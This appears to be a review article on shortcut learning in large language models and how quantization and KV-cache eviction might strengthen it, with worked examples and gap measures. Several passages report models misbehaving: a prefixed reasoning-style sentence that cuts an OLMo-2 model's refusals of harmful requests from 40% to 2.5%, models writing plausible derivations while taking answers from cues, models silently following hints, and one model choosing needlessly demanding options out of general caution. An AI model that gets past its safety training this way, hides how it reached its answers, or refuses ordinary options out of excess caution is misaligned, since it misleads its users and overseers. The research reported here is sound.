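# Shortcut learning in large language models and the effect of quantization and KV-cache eviction

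## What are shortcuts, and how are language models compressed?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token using billions of stored numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Shortcut learning is the tendency of such networks to learn a decision rule based on an incidental feature that usually accompanies the right answer. The rule works on typical data but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Compression reduces the memory and computation needed to run a trained model, chiefly by storing its numbers with fewer bits (quantization) or by discarding part of what it holds in memory about the text it is processing (KV-cache eviction).

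A compressed model can keep almost all of its average score and still get worse on a small set of unusual cases, which may be the ones where a shortcut already gives the wrong answer. Published results on whether this happens are mixed.

Compression is now ordinary practice, even for the largest open models. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit versions of leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, are available for the company's Blackwell chips. According to a model card on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, DeepSeek-V4 is released with its routed experts (sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token) already in a 4-bit format.

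### Shortcuts and the cases that expose them

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Their simplest example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions instead of the shapes, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved. Both rules fit the training data, and both would also score well on an ordinary test set, because researchers usually make one by randomly splitting a single pool of data.

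The standard example of a shortcut in text comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Researchers built the large datasets for this task by paying crowd workers to write hypotheses that fit a given label. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. Asked for a contradiction, a worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to contradict a sentence, and enough workers did it that negation became a sign that the answer was contradiction.

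*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such signs give away. The researchers trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis, so it could not be doing the task. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, one of the two main datasets, where always giving the most frequent answer would score 34.3%, and about 53% on the other, MultiNLI. They then split each test set into the items this classifier got right and those it got wrong, and ran three full inference models on both parts. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because items without giveaway words may be harder for other reasons too. But the gap does show how much the model's overall score of 86.5% depended on items that could be answered without reading the premise.

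In this example the word "not" is a spurious cue, a feature of the input that goes with the right answer without making it right. A case is cue-aligned if the cue points to the right answer and cue-conflicting if it points to a wrong one. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) gives a real cue-conflicting case from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which most claims with a negation are false. The claim is "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage." The evidence supports it, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood would wrongly judge it false.

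Negation is the best-known cue, but *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) also lists the overlap of words between a question and a passage, the position of the answer in a text, and writing style. Training does little to discourage models from using these cues. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual procedure minimises the average error, so a model will tend to use a cue that is strongly correlated with the answer and easier to learn than the real reason.

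Some invented counts make the consequence plain. Suppose a test has 1,000 sentence pairs and asks only whether the second sentence contradicts the first.

| Right answer | "Not" in second sentence | Cue | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | Aligned | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| No contradiction | No | Aligned | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Contradiction | No | Conflicting | 50 | 30 | 60% |
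| No contradiction | Yes | Conflicting | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All pairs | | | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |

A program that only searched for "not" would score 90% here. The model in the table scores 93.2% overall, which looks excellent, but it gets half of the cue-conflicting pairs wrong. If compression cut the number of right answers in the 40% row from 20 to 10, the overall score would fall only to 92.2%.

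A subgroup is any defined part of the test data, such as all the questions about one demographic group. Here, each of the four combinations of cue and answer is a subgroup. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the subgroup where it scores lowest, which is 40% in the table.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this measure to real data. They divided MultiNLI into six subgroups, according to which of the three answers was correct and whether the example contained a negation word. The smallest subgroup, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. After standard training, BERT, a language model of that period, had an accuracy of 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst subgroup. Its accuracy on the training examples was at least 99.9% even in the worst subgroup. So the model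 had fitted the exceptions in its training data without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Models are not always least accurate on the smallest subgroup. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, in MultiNLI, standard models tend to be least accurate on neutral examples with negation words. Accuracy on small subgroups is also hard to measure precisely. With 50 test items and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy will typically be off by about seven percentage points by chance. Sagawa's team changed the usual split of MultiNLI partly to get enough rare examples into the test set.

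### Quantization

A full-precision model, the baseline in most compression studies, usually stores each number in 16 bits. Quantization replaces those numbers with a few evenly spaced levels. The simplest recipe, which Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, set out for N bits, starts from the largest absolute value in a set of numbers and computes a step from it:

step = largest absolute value ÷ (2^(N−1) − 1)

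The computer divides each number by the step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. Multiplying the stored number by the step later gives an approximation of the original. With 4 bits, the step is one-seventh of the largest absolute value, so the stored whole numbers run from −7 to 7.

The largest of the four numbers 0.70, −0.32, 0.21 and −0.06 is 0.70, and the quantization step is 0.1. Adding a fifth number, 7.00, increases the step to 1.0.

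| Original | Restored, step 0.1 | Restored, step 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| −0.32 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| −0.06 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 7.00 | (not in the set) | 7.00 |

One large value has turned three of the others into zero and inflated the fourth by more than 40%.

Real networks contain values like that, mostly among the activations, which are the intermediate results a model computes for each input. Xiao's team found activation outliers roughly 100 times larger than most other values, always in the same few channels (fixed positions in the list of numbers that represents a token). Even with the 256 levels available at 8 bits, these outliers left the ordinary channels with only two or three usable levels. OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights, averaged 69.5% on four tasks at 16 bits, but 33.1% when its 8-bit activations used one step size for a whole matrix. Using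 a separate step size for each channel restored the average to 69.4%, but common hardware cannot do this efficiently.

Weights are usually quantized in small blocks, often of 128 numbers, each with its own step size, so that a large value reduces precision only in its own block. The 4-bit format in DeepSeek-V4 uses smaller blocks of 32. In the literature, W8A8 means 8-bit weights and activations, W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

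Three methods recur in the experiments on shortcuts and subgroups. All of them work on a finished model, without retraining it.

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds the weights of each layer in sequence and after each rounding adjusts the weights still to come, to offset the error in the layer's output. It brought models of 175 billion weights down to 3 or 4 bits in about four GPU hours.
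- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, rests on the finding that 1% of the weights or fewer matter far more than the rest, and that large activations reveal which ones. It scales those weights up before rounding and their inputs down by the same factor, which shrinks the relative error where it would hurt most.
- SmoothQuant divides the outlier channels of the activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it. The product stays the same, and both sides become easy enough to round for W8A8.

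Each method uses a calibration sample, a small set of text that the developer runs through the model to see which errors matter. Rare inputs will also be rare in this sample, which is one reason to suspect that compression may harm the model more on some inputs than on others. Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its sample and distort the model's behavior on other kinds of text, and that AWQ depends less on the sample because it uses only the average size of each channel.

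### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes individual weights, attention heads (parallel units inside a layer) or whole layers from a trained model. Models can still perform well after heavy pruning. In *Key, Value, Compress*, Javidnia, Rouhani and Koushanfar (2025) describe a case in which Llama-3-70B performed comparably to the original after half of its attention layers were removed.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, whereas quantization keeps each of a model's weights near its original value. If a distilled model relies more on a cue than its teacher did, the extra training or the smaller size may be responsible, and their effects are hard to separate.

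### Attention and the KV cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into attention weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

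output = softmax(q · Kᵀ ÷ √d) · V

Here q is the query, K and V hold the keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. A token whose key matches the query well contributes a lot to the output.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The model builds this cache while processing the prompt, a stage called prefill, and then adds one entry per layer for each token it generates.

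Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and a 16-bit number takes 2 bytes. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes for a single token and 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, on top of 140 GB for the weights. Newer designs can be leaner. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers and needs 65,536 bytes per token, by the calculation in *Minima-KV* (2026).

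When a server handles several texts at once, each needs its own cache, but they all share the model's weights. Together, the caches can therefore take up more memory than the weights. In *ThinKV*, Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT-OSS-20B generating about 32,000 tokens for each of 32 requests, where the caches take 50 GB and the weights take 40 GB.

The two main ways to shrink the KV cache after training are quantization, which uses fewer bytes per number, and eviction, which keeps fewer tokens. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) likewise distinguishes between changing the precision of stored states and changing which ones remain. The savings multiply, so going from 16 bits to 4 and keeping a quarter of the tokens would cut the 42 GB above to about 2.6 GB, ignoring some overhead.

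Quantization and eviction differ more in their risks than in their savings. Quantization keeps every token in a less exact form, while eviction removes tokens for the rest of the response, leaving only what later tokens had already absorbed from them. Singh warns that if the cache keeps too little, accuracy on tasks that depend on arbitrary earlier passages can collapse rather than decline gradually.

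*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) defines an eviction policy as the function that picks the token positions to keep within a fixed budget. Some policies favour recent tokens, and others favour tokens that have received much attention so far. Both kinds select tokens before the model has computed the queries it will use while answering, a limitation central to *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* by Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026). A token that looked unimportant in the prompt may turn out to hold the answer, and Bilal and colleagues note that aggressive eviction can remove instructions or evidence.

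Their equations also show how eviction could strengthen a shortcut. Because attention weights add up to one, deleting a token with weight a multiplies all the remaining weights by 1 ÷ (1 − a). Suppose the tokens that carry the real evidence hold 40% of the attention and the word "not" holds 15%. If the policy evicts the evidence tokens, the share of "not" rises to 25%, and no evidence remains to counter it. But a policy could just as well evict "not", which would remove the shortcut's trigger.

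### Three things called the long tail

Discussions of what compression harms often focus on the "long tail", the many rare cases that together make up a large share of a model's inputs. The term has at least three different meanings.

Rare cases in the training data can be rare facts, such as the birthplace of a minor poet whom the text mentions twice. A model that gets this wrong lacks a piece of knowledge and need not be relying on a cue. Rare cases can also be small demographic groups whom the data seldom describes or whose way of writing it seldom contains. Finally, they can be rare combinations of cue and answer, like the entailed sentences with a negation in MultiNLI. Everything in such a sentence may be common, since "not" is among the most frequent words in English and entailment is one of only three possible answers, but the pairing is rare.

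The senses can overlap, as in a set of celebrity photographs that Sagawa's team also studied, where hair colour was the answer and gender the spurious cue. The smallest subgroup was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. It is both a demographic group and a combination that conflicts with the cue. An image model averaged 94.8% accuracy on this dataset and 41.1% on its worst subgroup. Du and colleagues use the phrase in another sense, to describe words. In their account, models concentrate on the frequent words at the head of the distribution, which often serve as shortcuts, and learn the informative rare words poorly.

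Only the rare combinations are directly relevant to shortcuts. A compressed model that forgets obscure facts has lost knowledge, but it does not necessarily rely more on cues as a result. Better evidence about shortcuts would be a change in how the model treats cases that are alike except that the cue suggests the right answer in some and the wrong answer in others.

Compression might make a language model rely more on shortcuts. Spotting one common word probably takes less computation than comparing two sentences, so it might survive rounding errors and missing tokens that would disrupt the comparison. But compression might also make the cue harder to detect, along with everything else, so that the model makes more mistakes of every kind. The hypothesis to test is that quantizing a language model, or evicting tokens from its KV cache, makes it rely more often on spurious cues, so that its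 accuracy falls further on cue-conflicting cases than on cue-aligned ones.

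## Do current language models still decide by shortcuts?

Published tests still find shortcuts in current language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the two best performers in a twelve-model test from July 2026. Strong models resist some misleading cues much better than small ones, but neither size nor training in step-by-step reasoning has eliminated shortcuts.

### Where shortcuts come from

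A model can learn a shortcut in training, as the inference models did when they learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. The shortcut is then part of the weights and can affect the output whenever the cue appears. Stereotypes about a demographic group can work the same way.

The prompt can also introduce a shortcut that the model did not learn in training. Many prompts include a few solved examples, from which the model infers the task without any change to its weights (in-context learning). If every positive review among the examples contains the word "movie", the model may infer that "movie" means positive. The order of the answer options and a remark that a professor favours option C can also be cues. Cues in the prompt are easier to study than learned ones because anyone can add or remove them, while testing for a learned cue requires some idea of what the training data contained.

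Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, studied skewed examples in two GPT-2 models and four OPT models, the largest with 13 billion weights. They added a trigger to the examples with one label and then to test items with the other label. On a set of film reviews, OPT-13B's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 75.4% with a common word as the trigger, and to 62.3% with a neutral sentence. When the trigger was in the examples but not in the test reviews, accuracy fell by less than four points, so the larger drops were not simply due to worse examples. Larger models tended to lose more accuracy than smaller ones, though not on every dataset.

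In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, published a year later, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, which tests six cues, mainly in natural language inference. They ran it on GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-Pro and five open models, including three sizes of Llama 2. When they added a true but irrelevant phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

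Another part of the suite separates cue-aligned from cue-conflicting cases. The premise "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" contains "the student waited" as a complete clause but does not entail it. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right 95.9% of the time when the premise entailed such a clause and 0.8% of the time when it did not. GPT-4 was right 96.7% and 80.0% of the time, respectively. All of these models are now old, and later studies test whether their successors still behave this way.

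### Cues learned in training

Questions about one topic often share a grammatical pattern. In the MIT-led study *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this pattern to identify the topic. They further trained three OLMo-2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, on 21,606 short statements linking pairs of names, such as a city and its country. The statements covered places, people, organisations and creative works, and each of these domains had its own sequence of parts of speech. The wording was neutral (one thing "is related to" another), so that only the grammar indicated the topic.

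The researchers then changed the wording, the pattern or both. These are the shares of right answers for the largest model:

| Wording of the prompt | Topic's own pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

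The top row is the clearest evidence of a shortcut. Accuracy fell by more than half when the sentence had the grammar of another topic, even though the names and the relation between them stayed the same. The antonym row also suggests a shortcut, because the model answered as if nothing had changed when key words were replaced with their opposites.

The study became known for a stranger example, in which a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". In MIT's news account, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports that the models often gave the expected answer to complete nonsense. The table gives less support for that. Across the three sizes, the models gave the expected answer to random words 13% to 24% of the time, and slightly more often when the pattern belonged to the wrong topic. Grammar seems to have influenced the models mainly when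 the words still made some sense.

Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, using prompts from a public collection of training instructions. In a sentiment task, GPT-4o was right 69% of the time on reworded versions of prompts it had answered correctly, and 36% of the time on reworded versions of prompts it had answered incorrectly. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the collection, and because they sorted the prompts by whether the model had already answered them correctly, which would produce some gap whatever the cause. Llama-4-Maverick showed no gap in the same comparison.

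The most worrying result is that shortcuts can weaken safety training. The 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the request followed a sentence typical of step-by-step reasoning exercises, a kind of training data that contains no refusals. A sentence typical of maths exercises instead raised the refusal rate to 48%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes instead of showing it the right text, can also create shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent, a model that can call outside tools. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual questions that benefit from a web search, and half were maths problems that benefit from running Python code. In one version, every factual question began with the line "Source: WEB_INDEX_742", which carried no information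 about whether a search was needed.

After 30 training steps, the researchers put the same line in front of school maths problems. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the line and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because the agent could ignore what it found. A developer who checked only the final answers would have missed the extra searches.

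The mirrored condition had almost no effect. In this condition, the maths problems carried a marker associated with code, such as the header of a Python notebook, and the researchers looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. The notebook header lowered the rate of these calls by 0.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the conditions to the agent's lack of a successful habit of using Python that a marker could become associated with. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

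When they swapped the markers, code markers on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that the marker also has to fit the tool. The strength of the correlation also mattered. Another cue, an instruction about the answer format, raised needless searches on harder maths problems by 11.7 points when 80% of its appearances in training were on search questions, but had no such effect at 70%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary tool calls removed the effect.

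Yang and colleagues infer that agents may become more prone to such shortcuts as they get better at using a tool. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model, trained once per condition, that learned only one of its two tasks. Using Python may also have earned the model too little extra reward for any habit to form.

The same kind of training can teach a model to take its answer from a cue. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used maths problems whose question number was also the answer. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on these problems earned more reward than one trained on problems without the cue, but it failed when the number was missing or misleading. The researchers count a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer is right with the cue and wrong without it. Such responses still included a plausible derivation, although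 the model was confident of its final answer early in the text.

### Skipped reasoning steps

A model's written derivation therefore need not be how it reached its answer. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this by training small three-layer transformers from scratch on short chains of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. In one chain, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, which gives 96. To see whether a model used the middle step, they replaced the 18 with a random number. The model's answer should then change only if it uses that step.

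Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the questions and middle steps before training the models. When few middle steps were wrong, the models relied on them. When errors in these steps passed a critical level, the models switched to computing the answer directly from the question. That level depended on how reliable the questions were and rose when the direct computation was harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that training favours the simpler operation as long as it is accurate enough.

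They also tested shortcut features, with chains such as (a − b) × c modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are, and if c is 19, the answer can only be 0 or 19. They counted these values, along with c = 2, as shortcuts, and concluded that such features make models bypass the middle step, because replacing it often left the answer unchanged. (One sentence of the paper gives the opposite direction, but the conclusion and the figure caption agree on this one.)

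This part of the study is less convincing than the rest because a model that faithfully multiplies the replaced number by zero also gives the same answer. Simple counting shows that a perfect step-by-step solver would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut items and only about 8% of all items. Unchanged answers would be evidence of skipping only if they occurred well above those rates. The noise experiments do not have this problem, because changing the middle number in them always changes the answer.

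### Cues in the prompt

Option order is the simplest cue to test. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) includes a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose option A in all four orders the researchers tried, so it was right only when heat came first.

Stronger models are less biased by the position of an answer. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about videos. A small Phi-3.5 model chose option A 4.25 percentage points more often than A was correct, and option F 7.51 points less often than F was correct. GPT-5.6 Sol had no significant preference for the first option, but it still tended to choose the last too rarely.

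An average can hide this kind of instability. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that reordering the options in a social-bias test made 7.8% of the items flip between an answer and "unknown". Most of the flips cancelled out, so using a single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" by only 0.21 points.

Suggested answers have much larger effects. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave models medical questions with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Claude switched to the hinted answer 77% of the time, ChatGPT 72% and Gemini 82%. About half of Claude's responses to wrong hints mentioned the hint, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. Models trained to reason at length also follow hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve such models with public weights and found that they followed hints at average rates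 from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Hints that expressed an opinion or came from an improper source were the most effective, and a pattern in the order of the options was the least effective.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for instructions that are unrelated to the task but still change the results. One model wrote 24 candidate prompts, a filter removed any containing task-related words, and the best five served as the basis for new variants over three rounds. The researchers tested four models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights on seven benchmarks. For the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts gave an average accuracy of 73.2%, against 60.1% for the best standard prompt and 68.0% for a tool that optimises prompts for the task. For the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came close to the best alternative but did not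 beat it.

This shows that models are sensitive to prompts, but it is not clearly shortcut learning, because a prompt that raises accuracy does not point to any particular answer. Gibberish worked about as well on one hard science benchmark (55.2% against 54.4%) as long as it kept a few English words about the answer format, so the format instructions may account for much of the gain. Prompts also transferred poorly. OLMo-3-7B got 89.7% of a set of maths problems right with a prompt found for that set, but 14.2% with one found for medical questions.

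The same search produced prompts that made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A on the science benchmark 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% when it was directly told to pick the first answer. Batorski and colleagues had steered the search towards the theme of being first, so those prompts were closer to disguised instructions than to irrelevant text. Gibberish made the model choose A only 56.7% of the time.

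### Everyday questions and frontier models

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking. A short distance is usually a cue to walk, but here the car has to be at the car wash.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven open-weight models arrive at this mistake by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measuring how strongly each model preferred "walk" to "drive". The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve as in a question about going to a coffee shop, where the choice should depend on distance. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving, although it should have made "drive" the answer at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that got the car-wash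 question right, did so because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A wider test used 100 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether an object is a couch or a lamp, which determines whether the easy option, such as walking, will work or the person needs the more demanding one. Five people rated each scenario to confirm the right choice. The table gives the share of responses that chose the demanding option.

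| | When needed | When not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored perfectly if the test had contained only the cue-conflicting versions. The pairs show that it sometimes chose the demanding option out of general caution. All ten models made this mistake more often than they fell for the cue. The exception was questions like the original, where something has to be physically present, and models still often missed that requirement.

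Models score far lower on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible tasks from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026). The tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, include distances, prices or times that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 45.5% and MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the twelve models, in 8.8%. Scores fell further when the tasks included more irrelevant numbers. The models could often state the relevant fact when asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, so the failures were not due to missing knowledge.

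These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept the questions a strong model got wrong and rewrote the ones it solved. They also included no matching tasks that were possible, so a model that objected to every task would score well.

### Do scale and reasoning training help?

Studies disagree on whether larger models rely less on shortcuts. Tang and colleagues found larger models more prone to copy a cue from the examples, and in the MIT experiment, the largest OLMo-2 model's performance fell at least as much as that of the smaller ones when the sentence pattern changed. Li and colleagues found no steady trend with size on the car-wash question. But on SaliTrap, more capable models resisted shortcuts better, and each new version improved on the last. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% to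 45.5% between versions 5.4 and 5.5.

These results may be compatible, because a more capable model is better both at noticing regularities, including spurious ones, and at working out the right answer. Noticing regularities matters more when a handful of examples all share a trigger word, while working out the answer matters more when the model already knows enough to see that the cue is misleading.

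Reasoning step by step helps in some cases. In Shortcut Suite, it raised Gemini-Pro's accuracy on the hypotheses with added negations from 53.1% to 65.2%, but GPT-4 gained only four points there and lost twelve on another cue. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) offers an explanation. The study showed 23 models a group's answers, which were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In 20 mathematical and physical-science subjects, reasoning before answering made the models better at both rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones. In subjects that depend on recall, it did not improve both. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the model an independent way to check the cue and the model can complete that check.

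Models trained to reason can still rely on shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came second in Li's paired test, but it followed hints 41.2% of the time in *Lie to Me* and avoided the trap in only 23.8% of the SaliTrap problems. Shortcuts can also affect how a model reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning models chose their strategy partly based on irrelevant wording, and that starting the response with "Let" or "To" could change both its structure and its accuracy.

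### When a cue is legitimate evidence

Following a cue is often right. A short distance is a good reason to walk to a coffee shop, and a specialist's opinion is a good reason to reconsider a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%, and someone who is right 80% of the time on such questions says B. The chance that B is right is then (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%, and the model should switch to B. If that person were only guessing, the chance would stay at 40%.

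A high rate of hint-following does not by itself prove that a model is using a shortcut. In the medical test, the models also followed nearly all the correct hints, and a model with no other information should follow a source that is usually reliable. Following a cue becomes a shortcut when the model gives it more weight than its reliability justifies, or keeps following it when other information in the prompt determines the answer. A fair test therefore needs cases where the cue is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because otherwise a model can score well by ignoring opinions and distances.

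### Consequences for deployed systems

Deployed systems add many potential cues to what the user wrote, such as source labels, templates and formatting instructions. The tool-use experiment suggests that developers should also compare an agent's behaviour with and without these additions, since needless searches take time and cost money even when the answer is right. The refusal experiment is a reason to test safety behaviour with unusual phrasings as well as plain requests.

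A fix that works in isolation may also fail inside a product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning prompt that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials. When the same instructions were placed inside a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. This is only one question, but it shows why developers should test the complete system as it will run, with its real prompt.

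## How can one tell a stronger shortcut from a general loss of accuracy?

Compression usually lowers a model's accuracy on every kind of question, so a lower score on cue-conflicting cases does not by itself mean that the model relies more on the cue. For example, a hypothetical model might get 90% of cue-aligned cases and 60% of cue-conflicting cases right at full precision. One compressed version might score 86% and 54%, and another 75% and 51%.

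The 75/51 version lost accuracy on the conflicting cases but lost more on the aligned ones, so the gap between them shrank from 30 points to 24. In the 86/54 version, the gap grew to 32 points. Both versions are less accurate than the original, but only the 86/54 version may have a stronger shortcut.

### Measures of the gap

Let A and C be the full-precision model's accuracy on aligned and conflicting cases, and A′ and C′ the compressed model's. The absolute gap is A − C. The relative gap, (A − C) ÷ A, is that gap as a share of the aligned accuracy.

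Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, divide the relative gap of the compressed model by that of the original:

relative bias ratio = [(A′ − C′) ÷ A′] ÷ [(A − C) ÷ A]

A ratio above 1 means that the relative gap has widened. Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025), in *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, a study of models that match pictures to text, subtract instead of dividing. They also compare the share of its accuracy that the model loses on each kind of case:

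change in relative spurious gap = (A′ − C′) ÷ A′ − (A − C) ÷ A

added vulnerability = (C − C′) ÷ C − (A − A′) ÷ A

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, use two measures that work for any subgroup, including questions about rare facts:

subgroup retention rate = subgroup accuracy after compression ÷ subgroup accuracy before it

relative retention shift = subgroup retention rate − retention rate of the whole test

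A negative shift means the subgroup has kept less of its accuracy than the test as a whole. The table applies all these measures to the invented example, assuming that half of the test cases are aligned and half are conflicting.

| Measure | Full precision (90/60) | 86/54 version | 75/51 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 30 points | 32 points | 24 points |
| Relative gap | 33.3% | 37.2% | 32.0% |
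| Relative bias ratio | 1 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Change in relative spurious gap | 0 | +3.9 points | −1.3 points |
| Added vulnerability | 0 | +5.6 points | −1.7 points |
| Retention rate, aligned | 100% | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Retention rate, conflicting | 100% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Relative retention shift, conflicting | 0 | −3.3 points | +1.0 point |

The relative measures are closely related. The added vulnerability, for example, is the aligned retention rate minus the conflicting one. When a test consists of these two groups, all the relative measures agree on whether the gap has widened, so a paper that reports several of them has only one piece of evidence.

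The absolute and relative gaps can move in opposite directions. If compression lowered the model's two accuracies from 90% and 60% to 80% and 52%, the absolute gap would shrink from 30 points to 28, but the relative gap would grow from 33.3% to 35%. Both measures are valid, which is a good reason for researchers to publish the accuracies themselves.

The size of a relative measure can also mislead. The bias ratio is unstable when the original gap is small. Going from 90/89 to 90/88 doubles it, although the model has lost only one point. The relative retention shift depends on the share of conflicting cases in the test. If only a tenth of the cases were conflicting, the shift for the 86/54 version would be −5.2 points instead of −3.3.

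Ye and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to spurious cues, but it does not compare subgroups. It would fall from 60% to 51% in the 75/51 version, even though the gap between subgroups has narrowed.

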